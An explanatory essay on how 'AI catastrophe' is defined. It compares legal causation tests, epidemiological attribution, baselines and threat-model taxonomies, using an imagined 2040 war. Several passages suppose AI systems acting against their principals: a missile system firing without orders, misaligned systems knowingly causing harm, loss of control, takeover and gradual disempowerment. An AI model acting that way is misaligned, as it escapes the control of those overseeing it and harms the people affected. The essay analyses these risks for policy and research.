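# What counts as a catastrophe caused by AI, and how the definition changes risk estimates and policy

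## What it can mean to say that AI caused a catastrophe

An AI catastrophe is harm on a very large scale, such as a war, an epidemic or the collapse of essential services, that people trace at least in part to artificial intelligence. Researchers and forecasters estimate its probability, AI companies write safety rules to prevent it and legislators define it in statutes, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. The minimum harm ranges from about 50 deaths in one law to the deaths of a tenth of humanity in one forecasting tournament. Existential catastrophe is more severe still, and means human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers. Definitions also differ on the link they require between the AI and the harm. This difference is easier to overlook because it often depends on a single word, such as "caused", "involving" or "from".

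Varying AI's part in the same harm shows how much depends on the word "caused." Suppose that in 2040 two nuclear-armed states go to war and thirty million people die.

Saying that AI caused a war can mean several things. In autonomous action, the AI system takes the harmful steps itself. For example, a system that controls one side's missiles fires on the other side's cities without anyone ordering it to. In misuse, a person deliberately uses AI to do harm, as when a small group that wants a war uses an AI model to break into an early-warning network and fake an incoming attack. AI can also be a contributing tool, meaning one input to a human decision that ends badly. For example, one state's cabinet reads an AI summary of satellite pictures that wrongly describes a military exercise as preparations to invade, and strikes first, though nobody used the AI to start a war. In human reaction,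 people do the harm in response to AI, without an AI system carrying out the attack, advising on it or helping with it. For example, a government comes to believe that its rival will soon have an AI system powerful enough to dominate it, and bombs the rival's data centres before that can happen.

Unlike the previous four routes, cumulative harm has no single moment at which something goes wrong. In this case, both foreign ministries hand more and more of their reading, drafting and negotiating to AI systems over twenty years. Officials stop knowing their counterparts, and a border incident that an earlier generation would have settled by telephone turns into a war. The philosopher Toby Ord described something similar, on a larger scale, in *The Precipice* (2020). He thought that an AI system seizing control was the most plausible existential risk from AI, but he also named deliberate misuse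 and a "slow slide" in which AI systems gain an ever larger share of power. The blog post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes the passage and says it is unclear which of these Ord's estimate included.

### The tests that courts use

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, which covers Britain, the Commonwealth and the United States, describes legal causation as a two-part question. Conduct is usually a "cause in fact" if it made a difference to what happened. It is a "proximate cause" if its connection to the harm is close enough, and of the right kind, for someone to be held responsible.

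Under the but-for test, the usual test for cause in fact, conduct caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Forecasting questions about AI use the same test, sometimes in a looser form that also counts harm that would have been very unlikely without AI. The test is useful for prevention. If a war would not have happened without an incorrect AI summary, then a correct summary would have prevented it. Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law*, defends the but-for test as the best test of factual cause yet devised.

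The but-for test breaks down when two causes would each have been enough. In the standard example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. The house would still have burned without either one of them, so under the test neither fire caused the loss, a result courts find absurd. The same problem arises if the ministers had both the AI summary and a report from the state's own spies, who had independently made the same mistake. If either document would have persuaded the ministers, then under the test neither the AI nor the spies caused their decision. A similar problem arises when one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. If a group with AI help releases a virus on Monday, and a second group without AI was going to release the same virus on Friday, the epidemic would have happened anyway, so under the test the AI-assisted release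 did not cause it.

One way to repair the test is to describe the harm in more detail. The house would not have burned at that minute, in that pattern, without both fires. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, show why this approach counts too many things as causes. If the description of an injury includes the victim's hat, the hat becomes one of the injury's causes. Similarly, an army that plans its fuel deliveries with AI will fight a slightly different war from one that does not, so if the harm is "the war exactly as it happened", any use of AI counts as a cause.

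H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed a better test in their 1959 treatise *Causation in the Law*. They asked whether a condition belonged to a set of conditions that together were enough for the result, but would not have been enough without it. Richard Wright developed the idea in 1985 and called it NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Each of the two fires passes, because either one forms a sufficient set with oxygen, dry timber and a standing house, and that set would not be enough without the fire. Friday's virus does not pass, because its set needs a population that has not yet caught the disease, and by Friday there isn't one. The test also works for votes. If three people vote for a measure that needed two votes, no single vote was necessary, but each belongs to a pair that was enough.

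Wright's version is simple to apply to decisions. Information contributed to a decision if the person making it considered the information and counted it in favour of that choice. By that standard, the AI summary helped to cause the war, regardless of what the spies had written.

Many courts use vaguer words. British and Commonwealth judges speak of a "material contribution", and American judges of a "substantial factor". Weigand traces the American phrase to a 1911 article by Jeremiah Smith about which consequences a wrongdoer should be liable for. Smith accepted the but-for test as a test of fact, but the phrase spread anyway, helped by the first two Restatements of Torts, the American Law Institute's influential summaries of the law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that "substantial factor" handles the two fires only because it is too vague to give a wrong answer. Wright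 and Puppe call such phrases labels for an unexplained conclusion, and the Institute dropped "substantial factor" from its third Restatement. Some lawyers would abandon every alternative to the but-for test. The Federal Court of Australia's *Understanding Causation and Attribution of Responsibility* argues that causation means but-for necessity and nothing else. That position is consistent, but it implies that neither of the two fires caused the damage.

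The but-for test also counts too many things as causes. The air over England was probably necessary for the defeat of the Spanish Armada, but nobody calls it a cause. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) imagines someone helping a stranger across the road, which changes who is born later and leads to a permanent dictatorship a century afterwards. Similarly, an AI calendar that books a minister onto a later flight could be a but-for cause of a war. One remedy Greaves considers is to count only chains of events that a person could have predicted, or that would still have happened if the starting conditions had been slightly different.

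The law uses proximate cause to cut causal chains short. Hart and Honoré argue that a free, informed and voluntary human act breaks the chain, as does a freak coincidence. Suppose a man sets a bomb against a prison wall, knowing it will kill the guard on the other side, and the fuse goes out. A passer-by relights it because he enjoys explosions. Under the usual doctrine, the first man did not legally cause the guard's death.

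On this view, AI has a much smaller causal role in the imagined war. The group that fakes the attack and the government that bombs the data centres both act deliberately, so AI becomes background in both cases. The cabinet with the faulty summary is a harder case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an intervening person breaks the causal chain only if, among other things, the earlier party did not supply the motive and the person acted with great culpability. Ministers who honestly believed a false warning arguably meet neither condition, which would leave the AI in the chain. Some courts instead ask whether the intervening act was foreseeable. Misuse of AI plainly is, so under that test AI would still count as a cause when someone misuses it.

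This may be a reasonable way to decide who should pay or go to prison, but it works badly for estimating risk. In three of the four routes, a human decision comes between the AI and the deaths, so an estimate that stops at the first such decision leaves out all three. Wagner (2024), in *Causal AI*, also treats proximate cause as a normative question rather than a factual one, and a probability is supposed to be about facts. Still, everyday judgement tends to agree with Hart and Honoré. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, concludes that psychology experiments support their two main principles, abnormality and choice. Someone asked only whether AI caused the war may well answer that the generals did.

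Computer scientists have proposed exact definitions of causation but haven't agreed on one. *Productive Actual Causation* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) compares the leading candidates on two awkward cases. In one, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first, much like Monday's virus. In the other, a switch sends current through one of two circuits, and a lamp lights either way. Most people would say that Suzy broke the bottle and that the switch did not light the lamp. The dominant definition, by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, counts both Suzy's throw and the switch as causes, while a rival definition by Sander Beckers and Joost Vennekens counts neither.

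Lee and Bareinboim offer a definition that gets both cases right if the model includes the steps between the cause and the outcome, such as whose rock actually hit. Without those steps the two cases look the same, and so would two wars in which AI played different roles. An AI system that chose which of two borders an invasion would cross is like the switch. An AI system that talked a government into invading, a day before its generals would have done so, is closer to Suzy.

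### One thousand futures

Courts and incident databases look back at one event, while a risk estimate gives the probability that one type of thing will cause a certain type of harm. Wagner takes this distinction from the economic analysis of law. An invented example can combine the two. Someone judges each possible future as a court would, looking back from its end, and then counts the futures in which AI caused a catastrophe.

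Suppose the rest of the century could go in 1,000 equally likely ways. In 100 of them a catastrophe occurs, defined here as harm that kills at least ten million people. The table sorts these 100 futures by what AI does in them.

| AI's part in the catastrophe | Futures | Running total | Probability if the definition stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI acts on its own | 10 | 10 | 1% |
| Misuse that would have failed without AI | 15 | 25 | 2.5% |
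| AI advice is a necessary link in a decision for war | 20 | 45 | 4.5% |
| People fight a war over AI | 5 | 50 | 5% |
| People use AI, but it changes nothing | 30 | 80 | 8% |
| AI plays no part | 20 | 100 | 10% (every catastrophe) |

Two people could agree on how likely each of these futures is and still report risks of 1% and 8%, because they count different futures as catastrophes caused by AI. Neither would be mistaken, and new evidence about AI would not resolve the difference.

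The legal tests include different rows. A strict reading of proximate cause, on which any voluntary human act breaks the chain, gives 1%. The but-for test gives 5%. It includes the five wars over AI, although these may be caused by beliefs about AI, since a government could start such a war over a rival's system that did not exist. NESS gives between 5% and 8%, depending on how many of the 30 futures in the fifth row it includes. Suppose that in 12 of them the people in charge read AI advice and counted it in favour of what they did, but would have done the same without it. NESS adds those 12, for a total of 6.2%. In the other 18, the AI only ran the army's payroll, so they would count only if mere involvement were enough.

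Cumulative harm has no row of its own because the but-for test gives different results depending on whether it is applied to each use of AI or to all of them together. The war that followed twenty years of weakened diplomacy would still have happened if any single use of AI had been removed, but not if all of them had been. Testing each use separately would put this war in the fifth row, while testing AI as a whole would put it with the wars in which AI was a necessary link. Testing AI as a whole seems closer to the truth here, but Wright and Puppe point out that when conditions are lumped together, irrelevant ones can be counted as causes along with the real ones.

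Counting mere involvement has a different problem: the count grows as AI spreads. Suppose that in fifteen years every army, hospital and ministry uses AI all day. The 20 futures in which AI plays no part then move up a row, and the figure for involvement rises from 8% to 10%, which includes every catastrophe. Yet AI may still make the difference in only 50 of those futures. That number might also rise if people give AI systems more weapons or more authority, but a count of involvement cannot show whether it has. Electricity already plays some part in nearly every modern disaster, so a list of disasters involving electricity would be of little use.

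### Shares that add up to too much

Half of the futures in which AI makes the difference are wars: 20 in which AI advice tipped the decision and 5 that people fought over AI. Those 25 also count as catastrophes caused by war. If we assume for simplicity that none of the other 75 catastrophes is a war, a list of risks by cause would show 5% for AI, 2.5% for war, and 5% for the 50 futures in which AI made no difference. These add up to 12.5%, although the chance of catastrophe is only 10%, because the 25 wars are counted twice.

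The 25 wars belong under both headings, because they would not happen without AI, and they also would not happen if states had some reliable way to avoid war. But adding up the figures in the list, or subtracting them from the total to find the remaining risk, counts those wars twice. Subtracting 5% and 2.5% from 10% leaves 2.5%, which is half the true figure for everything else.

Epidemiologists have dealt with this problem for decades. Their attributable fraction is the share of a disease in a population that they attribute to one exposure, such as smoking. According to *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, the fractions for all the exposures can sum to more than 100%, for the same reason as with the wars. In 1976 Kenneth Rothman described disease as the result of sets of "component causes" that are sufficient only together. The *Educational note* on types of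 causes gives the example of a younger woman whose heart attack had smoking and the contraceptive pill among its components. If the attack needed both, it counts in full toward the fraction for each.

Some of the excess can come from comparing exposed people with the wrong baseline. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* works through a case in which 20% of people have an exposure that doubles their cancer risk, another 30% have one that triples it, and nobody has both. The standard formula assigns 16.7% of cancers to the first exposure and 37.5% to the second, 54.2% in all, but together they account for only about 44%. The sum is too high even though the groups don't overlap, because each calculation treats everyone outside its own group as having the ordinary risk, when some of them have the other exposure.

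A list can avoid double counting by giving each combination of causes its own entry. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* proposes a version of this for disease, with weights that sum to 100%. For the imagined futures, the entries would be 2.5% for AI without war, 2.5% for AI and war together, and 5% for neither. Lists of global risks could do the same, but they would be longer.

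Epidemiology has a distinction similar to the one between but-for and NESS causation. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* discusses Sander Greenland and James Robins's distinction between "excess" cases, which would not have occurred without the exposure, and "etiologic" cases, to which the exposure contributed. In the example, AI has 50 excess catastrophes and 62 etiologic ones. Which number to report depends on the question. As *Unraveling Causality* puts it, counterfactual models address "what if?" and sufficient-cause models address "why does it happen?" A government deciding whether to restrict AI needs the excess count of 50, while a historian explaining why the wars and epidemics happened would want to include AI's part in all 62.

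### Compared with what

Every but-for claim compares the actual world with one in which something is missing, so someone has to decide what that other world contains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a sailor who drowns after the defendant destroyed the ship's life preserver. Without that act, the preserver might have been ready on its hook, or heavy seas might have wrecked it anyway. The comparison world is the baseline, and people use at least three baselines for AI, not always explicitly.

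The count of 15 futures in which an attack would have failed without AI uses a world with no AI as its baseline. If the attackers could instead use AI models from two years earlier, and those would have been good enough in 9 of the 15, newer models make the difference in 6, and the risk from misuse falls from 1.5% to 0.6%. A company deciding whether to release a model might use a baseline that includes every other company's models already on sale. If the attackers would have succeeded with those in 13 of the 15, the company's own contribution is 2 futures, or 0.2%. "Uplift", the term for how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the baseline tools, also shrinks as the baseline tools improve.

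All three figures are correct, but the last behaves oddly when several companies sell similar models. If six companies sell equally capable models, withdrawing any one of them would change almost nothing, as with the two fires, but withdrawing all six would prevent 15 catastrophes. The separate shares can therefore add up to less than the whole, whereas in the war example they added up to more. A regulator who looked at only one company at a time could find hardly any risk from any of them.

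A baseline without AI also removes AI's benefits. Suppose that in 20 of the 900 quiet futures, doctors used AI to stop an epidemic that would otherwise have killed ten million people. Without AI, 50 catastrophes would disappear and 20 new ones would occur. AI is a but-for cause of catastrophe in 50 of the 1,000 futures, or 5%, but on balance it adds 3 percentage points to the risk. An estimate of "the risk from AI" could mean either number.

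Ord's book separates direct risks, which could themselves bring about an existential catastrophe, from risk factors, which make one more likely indirectly. His leading example of a risk factor is war between great powers. Even if most people survived, such a war could push states to build more dangerous weapons and make them less able to cooperate against other threats. The distinction also applies to smaller catastrophes. AI is a direct risk in the 10 futures in which it acts on its own, and a risk factor for war in the 20 in which its advice tips a cabinet into war. Measuring a risk factor means comparing the total risk with what it would be without that factor, so the result again depends on the choice of baseline.

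Published estimates do not always cover both direct and indirect harm. *Great power conflict*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe "directly due to war" in the next century between 0.05% and 2%. The word "directly" excludes a war whose worst harm comes through a weapon or rivalry that outlasts it. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord did not class even "natural" pandemics as natural risks, because human activity may make them more likely to start and travel helps them spread. His reason was practical: humanity's survival for 2,000 centuries is good evidence that natural risks are low, but that evidence does not carry over to a danger that people have since made worse. If the same rule were applied to AI, any war that AI made more likely would count as partly an AI risk, though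 few lists of risks go that far.

### How much harm, and by when

A definition specifies a causal test, how large the harm must be, and by when it must happen, often in a single sentence. Changing the size threshold or the deadline can change AI's share even if the causal test stays the same.

Deciding how much harm counts as a catastrophe is difficult mainly for the most extreme outcomes. Greaves shows that human extinction is too narrow a definition of existential catastrophe, since it omits a permanent worldwide dictatorship and a nuclear war whose survivors never rebuild an advanced civilisation. If the definition instead requires the actual loss of most of the future's value, nobody living just after a takeover could be certain that it qualified, because the regime might yet fall. Definitions based on the number of deaths avoid this uncertainty, but they leave out the dictatorship.

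Raising the threshold also changes the mix of causes. Suppose that only 20 of the 100 catastrophes would kill a tenth of humanity: 8 in which AI acts on its own, 2 cases of misuse, 5 of the wars and 5 in which AI makes no difference. The chance of an AI catastrophe drops from 5% to 1.5%, but AI's share of all catastrophes rises from half to three quarters. Someone could quote these figures accurately to argue either that AI is the chief danger or that the danger from AI is small.

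Time matters most when harm is slow. At common law, a death used to count as homicide only if it came within a year and a day of the act. Judges adopted this limit for policy reasons, even though an act can cause a death much later. Definitions of AI harm that require a single incident, or count only harm within a fixed period, can similarly exclude a decline that takes twenty years.

The end date of a forecasting question can even reverse the answer to the but-for test. Suppose AI advice sets off a war in 2040 that the same two states would otherwise have fought in 2070. If the question closes in 2050, AI caused the war, because without the advice there would have been none by then. If it closes in 2100 and asks only whether there would have been a war by then, AI doesn't count as a cause, even though the people who died in 2040 lost thirty years. Courts, by contrast, generally treat whatever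 brings a death forward as a cause of it, since everyone dies eventually.

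## How threat models sort the routes to catastrophe

Estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe requires a list of the ways one might happen. Each entry is a threat model, which describes who or what does the harm, by which steps, and with what result. Researchers sort threat models into a few categories, usually for a practical purpose such as deciding what to test or whom to hold responsible. If a route fits no category, they can leave it out of the estimate by accident. The imagined war of 2040 is a good way to check for such omissions, because every version of it kills the same thirty million people.

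### Accident, misuse and structure

In the late 2010s, analysts commonly divided AI risks into misuse, in which people use AI unethically, and accidents, in which an AI system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories tend to consider only the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the system or the system that failed. They added a third category, structure, for harm that arises because a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions.

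Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural risk with the European railways of 1914. On one prominent account, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to cause and widen the First World War. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow. Changing one malicious person's motives can prevent misuse, and a more careful engineer can prevent an accident, but changing any one person's behaviour barely changes a structural risk.

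Every version of the 2040 war fits this scheme. The missile system that fires without orders is an accident, the faked attack is misuse, and the bombing of the data centres and the twenty-year decay of diplomacy are structural. The cabinet that acts on a faulty AI summary is harder to place. The faulty summary is an accident, but if the ministers relied on it because they had ten minutes to decide, the time pressure is a structural cause.

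Real accidents often have this mixture. After an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared oversensitive braking would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting their unit.

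The Uber case also raises the question of negligence, which is neither an innocent accident nor deliberate misuse. One participant in an online discussion, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, took the original argument to be that negligence might account for much, perhaps most, of the existential risk from AI. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, replied that calling something an accident does not excuse the company that deployed the product. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" sounded more like a claim that nobody in particular was in the wrong. A company might therefore prefer the word "structural" for a disaster that its own haste helped to cause. Almost every disaster has some structural causes, and *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* points out that a category limited to disasters where these causes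 are especially important would have vague boundaries.

### Who made it, and what they meant

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort harms by accountability. They ask whose actions led to the harm, whether those people formed a united group, and whether they acted deliberately. Their method comes from fault trees in safety engineering, where every question has a yes or no answer, so every case falls into a category. They admit that covering every case proves little by itself, since sorting disasters by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case.

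The tree begins with harm to a whole society that AI technology "precipitates". If no single group is mainly accountable for creating the technology, the harm falls under diffusion of responsibility. The example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. If a single group is mainly accountable, the category depends on what its members expected and intended. The harm is bigger than expected if they foresaw no large effect, and worse than expected if they foresaw a large effect but no serious danger. If they saw the danger and went ahead for profit or influence, the category is willful indifference. If they wanted to do harm, it is weaponisation, by criminals or by a state.

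Critch and Russell take slow harm seriously, and one of their stories closely resembles the version of the 2040 war in which diplomacy decays. A company sells AI mediation software to governments. The software learns to settle small disputes in ways that please the staff, while agreements between governments grow more complex. Governments come to depend on the software, trade relations decline and wars become more frequent. Critch and Russell class this as "worse than expected" because one company made the software. If the foreign ministries had bought their systems from a dozen companies, the same decline would probably count as "diffusion of responsibility".

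The questions are about the people who create a system, so they give odd results when someone else does the harm. In the case of the small group that fakes an attack with a commercial AI model, the company that made the model expected it to have a large impact and knew that someone might misuse it, but did not want that to happen. Taken literally, those answers classify the case as willful indifference, even if the company worked hard on safeguards. Critch and Russell evidently mean such cases to count as criminal weaponisation, since they mention someone repurposing delivery-drone software to carry explosives. The opposite problem arises with the missile system, which counts as state weaponisation because its makers built it to harm someone, although nobody ordered the strike.

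A tree can also be exhaustive only for the cases it admits. A tree of harms precipitated by AI technology, for example, probably excludes a war that a government starts over a rival AI system that turns out not to exist.

### Sorting by what a developer can do

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sorts routes to severe harm into four groups, putting together those that call for similar safeguards. It addresses AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. In misuse, a user instructs the system to do harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the system knowingly does harm against the developer's wishes. In a mistake, the system does harm without knowing it. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour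 or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm.

"Knowingly" is used here in a technical sense that covers any harmful output caused by the model or its training, rather than by missing information about the outside world. The system doesn't have to be aware of anything. An AI system that jokes about death with someone, not knowing that the person is at a funeral, has made a mistake. The cabinet's faulty summary could therefore belong to either category, even with identical wording. It would be misalignment if training had rewarded the model for alarming summaries, and a mistake if nobody had given the model the notice announcing the military exercise.

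Shah and colleagues name four areas of risk but work on only two, misuse and misalignment. They leave out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, has already made severe harm from human error extremely unlikely, and they expect it to work about as well for AI. They leave out structural risks because these often need individual solutions, including new norms and institutions that an AI developer cannot supply. This is a sensible way to plan technical research, and they state that the four areas are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. But someone who used their scope as a definition of AI risk would count only 25 of the 1,000 imagined futures, half as many as they would count under the but-for test.

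The words "against the developer's wishes" leave another gap. A government that builds an AI weapon and uses it as planned is itself the developer, so the attack is neither misuse nor misalignment. Critch and Russell would call it state weaponisation.

### The international report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) offers the broadest official classification, and its advisory panel included nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions range from fabricated information to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. The faulty summary and the missile system therefore both count as malfunctions, whereas Shah and colleagues might put them in separate categories.

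In the international report, systemic risks are those from widespread use of highly capable AI across society and the economy. The EU's AI Act uses the same term for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. An epidemic that terrorists started with an AI model's help could therefore be a systemic risk under the Act, but it belongs under malicious use in the report.

The report also covers fewer systemic risks than it once did. According to *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), the first full edition covered labour markets, the global divide in AI research, market concentration and single points of failure, the environment, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition's only sections on systemic risks are about labour markets and human autonomy. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their subject to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the work of other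 bodies, such as a United Nations panel. None of their eight sections on particular risks is about war between states.

An earlier edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), had a category that might have helped classify wars over AI. It distinguished risks from "cross-cutting risk factors", conditions that contribute to several risks at once. An AI arms race would fit that description, much as Ord counts great-power war as a risk factor.

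The table shows where each version of the 2040 war would go.

| Route | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Critch and Russell | Shah and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous action | Accident | Depends on what the makers expected and wanted | Misalignment or mistake | Malfunction |
| Misuse | Misuse | Weaponisation | Misuse, if the developer did not want it | Malicious use |
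| Contributing tool | Accident, often with structural causes | Usually worse than expected | Misalignment or mistake | Malfunction |
| Human reaction | Structure | Unclear | Structural, if anywhere | No clear place |
| Cumulative harm | Structure | Diffusion of responsibility, or worse than expected | Structural | Systemic |

The four classifications agree fairly well on misuse and differ most on human reaction. Some researchers avoid categories. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes each risk along several dimensions, such as whether anyone intended it and whether one agent or many took part. It classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents and no simple line from cause to effect. This approach leaves fewer gaps, but it does not specify which combinations count as catastrophes caused by AI.

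### The case for counting less

A narrow definition, limited to a known kind of actor and a known mechanism, helps companies and courts act on a risk. One example is the fear that someone without scientific training will use an AI model to make a dangerous virus. This threat model specifies the person, the tool and the point at which the tool matters, so a company can test whether its model provides the missing help. If the model doesn't, the company has reason to think this route is closed for now. If it does, the company can add safeguards and pay a team to try to get past them. If an attack happens anyway, a court can question the people involved about what they did.

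Evidence also builds up faster on a route like this. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), published in November, draws on model evaluations, incident statistics and expert assessments. It cites an international group of experts who warned in April that AI was reducing the expertise needed for a biological attack. The results could have pointed the other way, which would have given someone who estimated the risk at 2% a reason to lower that figure.

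No test of a single model would reveal a gradual weakening of diplomacy, no company could stop it alone, and it would be hard to say who should pay for it. A regulator with forty staff may do more good with a definition that covers 25 of the imagined futures and helps it decide what to do about them than with one that covers 80, including 30 in which AI made no difference.

This is a good argument for how to divide up work, but a weaker one about how large the risk is, because the routes people can test may not be the most likely ones. If most of the danger comes from how people and institutions respond to AI systems that work as intended, safety engineers could do their part perfectly and still leave most of it in place.

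### Harm without a disobedient system

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that researchers have concentrated on the decisive hypothesis, in which an existential catastrophe is an abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. Although Ord described a "slow slide", he wrote that he used "catastrophe" to mean a single decisive event. In Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

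Her illustration is also set in 2040, when fake content has made rational public debate hard and insecure household devices have given criminals a way to attack power grids. Surveillance has worn away trust in government. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and rival blocs have split the world economy. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. People who no longer trust official information are slow to cooperate, governments are too busy with domestic problems to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

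An attack sets off this collapse, so most of the classifications would record it as misuse. That label is accurate, but it leaves out Kasirzadeh's main point, that the same attack on a healthier society would have caused only a brief disruption. Under the NESS test, the weakened institutions and the attack both count as causes. A definition based only on the final step would attribute all of the harm to the attackers and ignore the previous fifteen years, when the institutions weakened.

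*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a path to catastrophe that needs no triggering event. It starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Consumer spending accounts for about 70% of US economic output, and most consumers earn their money by working. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI takes over that work, economies and governments will need people less. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen roughly as follows.

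Companies replace staff with AI because it is cheaper and faster, and companies that refuse lose business to their competitors. Wages fall as a share of the economy, so businesses have less reason to make what ordinary people want. Tax revenue shifts from wages to the profits of AI, so governments have less reason to keep citizens educated or content. Kulveit and colleagues compare these governments to states that live on oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens. Automated police and armies remove another check on governments, because human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. AI systems also produce and spread more of the culture, so ideas that harm people no longer die out when the communities that hold them fail.

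Obvious remedies for one problem can worsen another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, it would replace lost wages, but citizens would rely on the state for money while the state no longer needed them. The state could also limit harmful AI-made culture, but only by gaining power over what people read and hear.

Kulveit and colleagues stress that society as a whole can drift away from what people want even if no AI system disobeys and each one meets its own goals. A company could test every model for misuse and misalignment, find nothing, and still contribute to that drift.

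Whether the outcome counts as a catastrophe depends on the measure of harm. In the milder version, people remain comfortable, perhaps richer than today, but can no longer steer the economy or the state. This might kill nobody, in which case it would not meet a threshold based on deaths, but Kulveit and colleagues count a permanent loss of control like this as an existential catastrophe. In the harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford to live. That would meet any threshold, although no one could date it to a particular day.

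### Can anyone estimate it?

Critics may say that a category this broad has no limits. If any effect of AI on society can contribute to the catastrophe, nobody can list the contributions, let alone estimate their probabilities. Kasirzadeh considers a version of this objection, that tracking and predicting so many small disruptions may be impossible in practice.

It is also unclear what would prove such a theory wrong, since someone who believed it could take almost any economic news as support. High unemployment would fit Kulveit and colleagues' account, but so would prosperity, because in its milder version they expect strong growth to hide the loss of influence.

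Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is an advantage, because the real world is complex and a simple story about one rogue machine leaves most of it out. She proposes monitoring for early signs of instability and using computer simulations to study how the disruptions affect one another. This research would be worth doing, but proposing it doesn't answer the objection. She leaves open where the critical thresholds lie and acknowledges that nobody knows how the different feedback loops would interact.

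Kulveit and colleagues come closer to a testable theory by suggesting what to measure, including AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, and the share of popular culture that people still create. If AI's share of the economy rose to half while voters kept changing governments and those governments kept overruling the largest AI companies, that would be evidence against the theory. The evidence would be stronger if the theory's supporters had said beforehand which results would change their minds, but Kulveit and colleagues still list where the tipping points are as an open question.

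Forecasters can also assign a probability to a diffuse process. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 estimate by Andrew Critch, who co-wrote *TASRA*, of an additional 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. He placed 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040. Many people will find that figure far too high, but the dates make it possible to check. If people are still firmly in charge of governments and major industries in 2040, most of the forecast will have failed.

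*Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) makes a more specific criticism, that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues both assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. But AI development needs chip factories, reliable electricity and investors who expect a return, and in Kasirzadeh's scenario these are among the first things to fail. If social disruption also slowed AI development, the damage might partly limit itself.

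The objection is strong against any single probability for "cumulative harm", but much weaker against a written-out chain of steps, such as the one from wages to taxes to representation. It also applies to some narrow threat models. Nobody has data on how often superintelligent systems seize control, and Bengio and colleagues note that evidence on risks from future capabilities comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Leaving cumulative harm out of a total treats its probability as zero, which is also an estimate and is hard to defend. A forecaster who can't put a figure on it could instead say that the total covers only the routes they could assess.

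### Wars over AI

The classifications handle human reaction worse than any other route, although its steps can be as clear as those of misuse. Two scenarios, one about nuclear weapons and the other about sabotage, show how human reaction might lead to catastrophe.

Nuclear deterrence relies on each side being able to strike back after an attack, usually with mobile missiles or hidden submarines. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe how AI could undermine this. If one state becomes much better at processing data from satellites and other sensors, it may be able to find its rival's missiles and destroy them first. The rival, even if it only wants to defend itself, then has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, before it loses the ability to respond. Even if the fighting involved no AI, Zwetsloot and Dafoe think it would be correct to say that AI raised the risk of the war.

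Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND, a research organisation, argued in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) that belief in an AI capability can make deterrence less stable even if the capability doesn't exist. Suppose one government falsely hints that its AI can track every enemy submarine. The rival can't check the claim, because no state would reveal how its tracking works, so it orders its submarine captains to be ready to fire at short notice. The first government detects the change, takes it for preparation to attack, and strikes.

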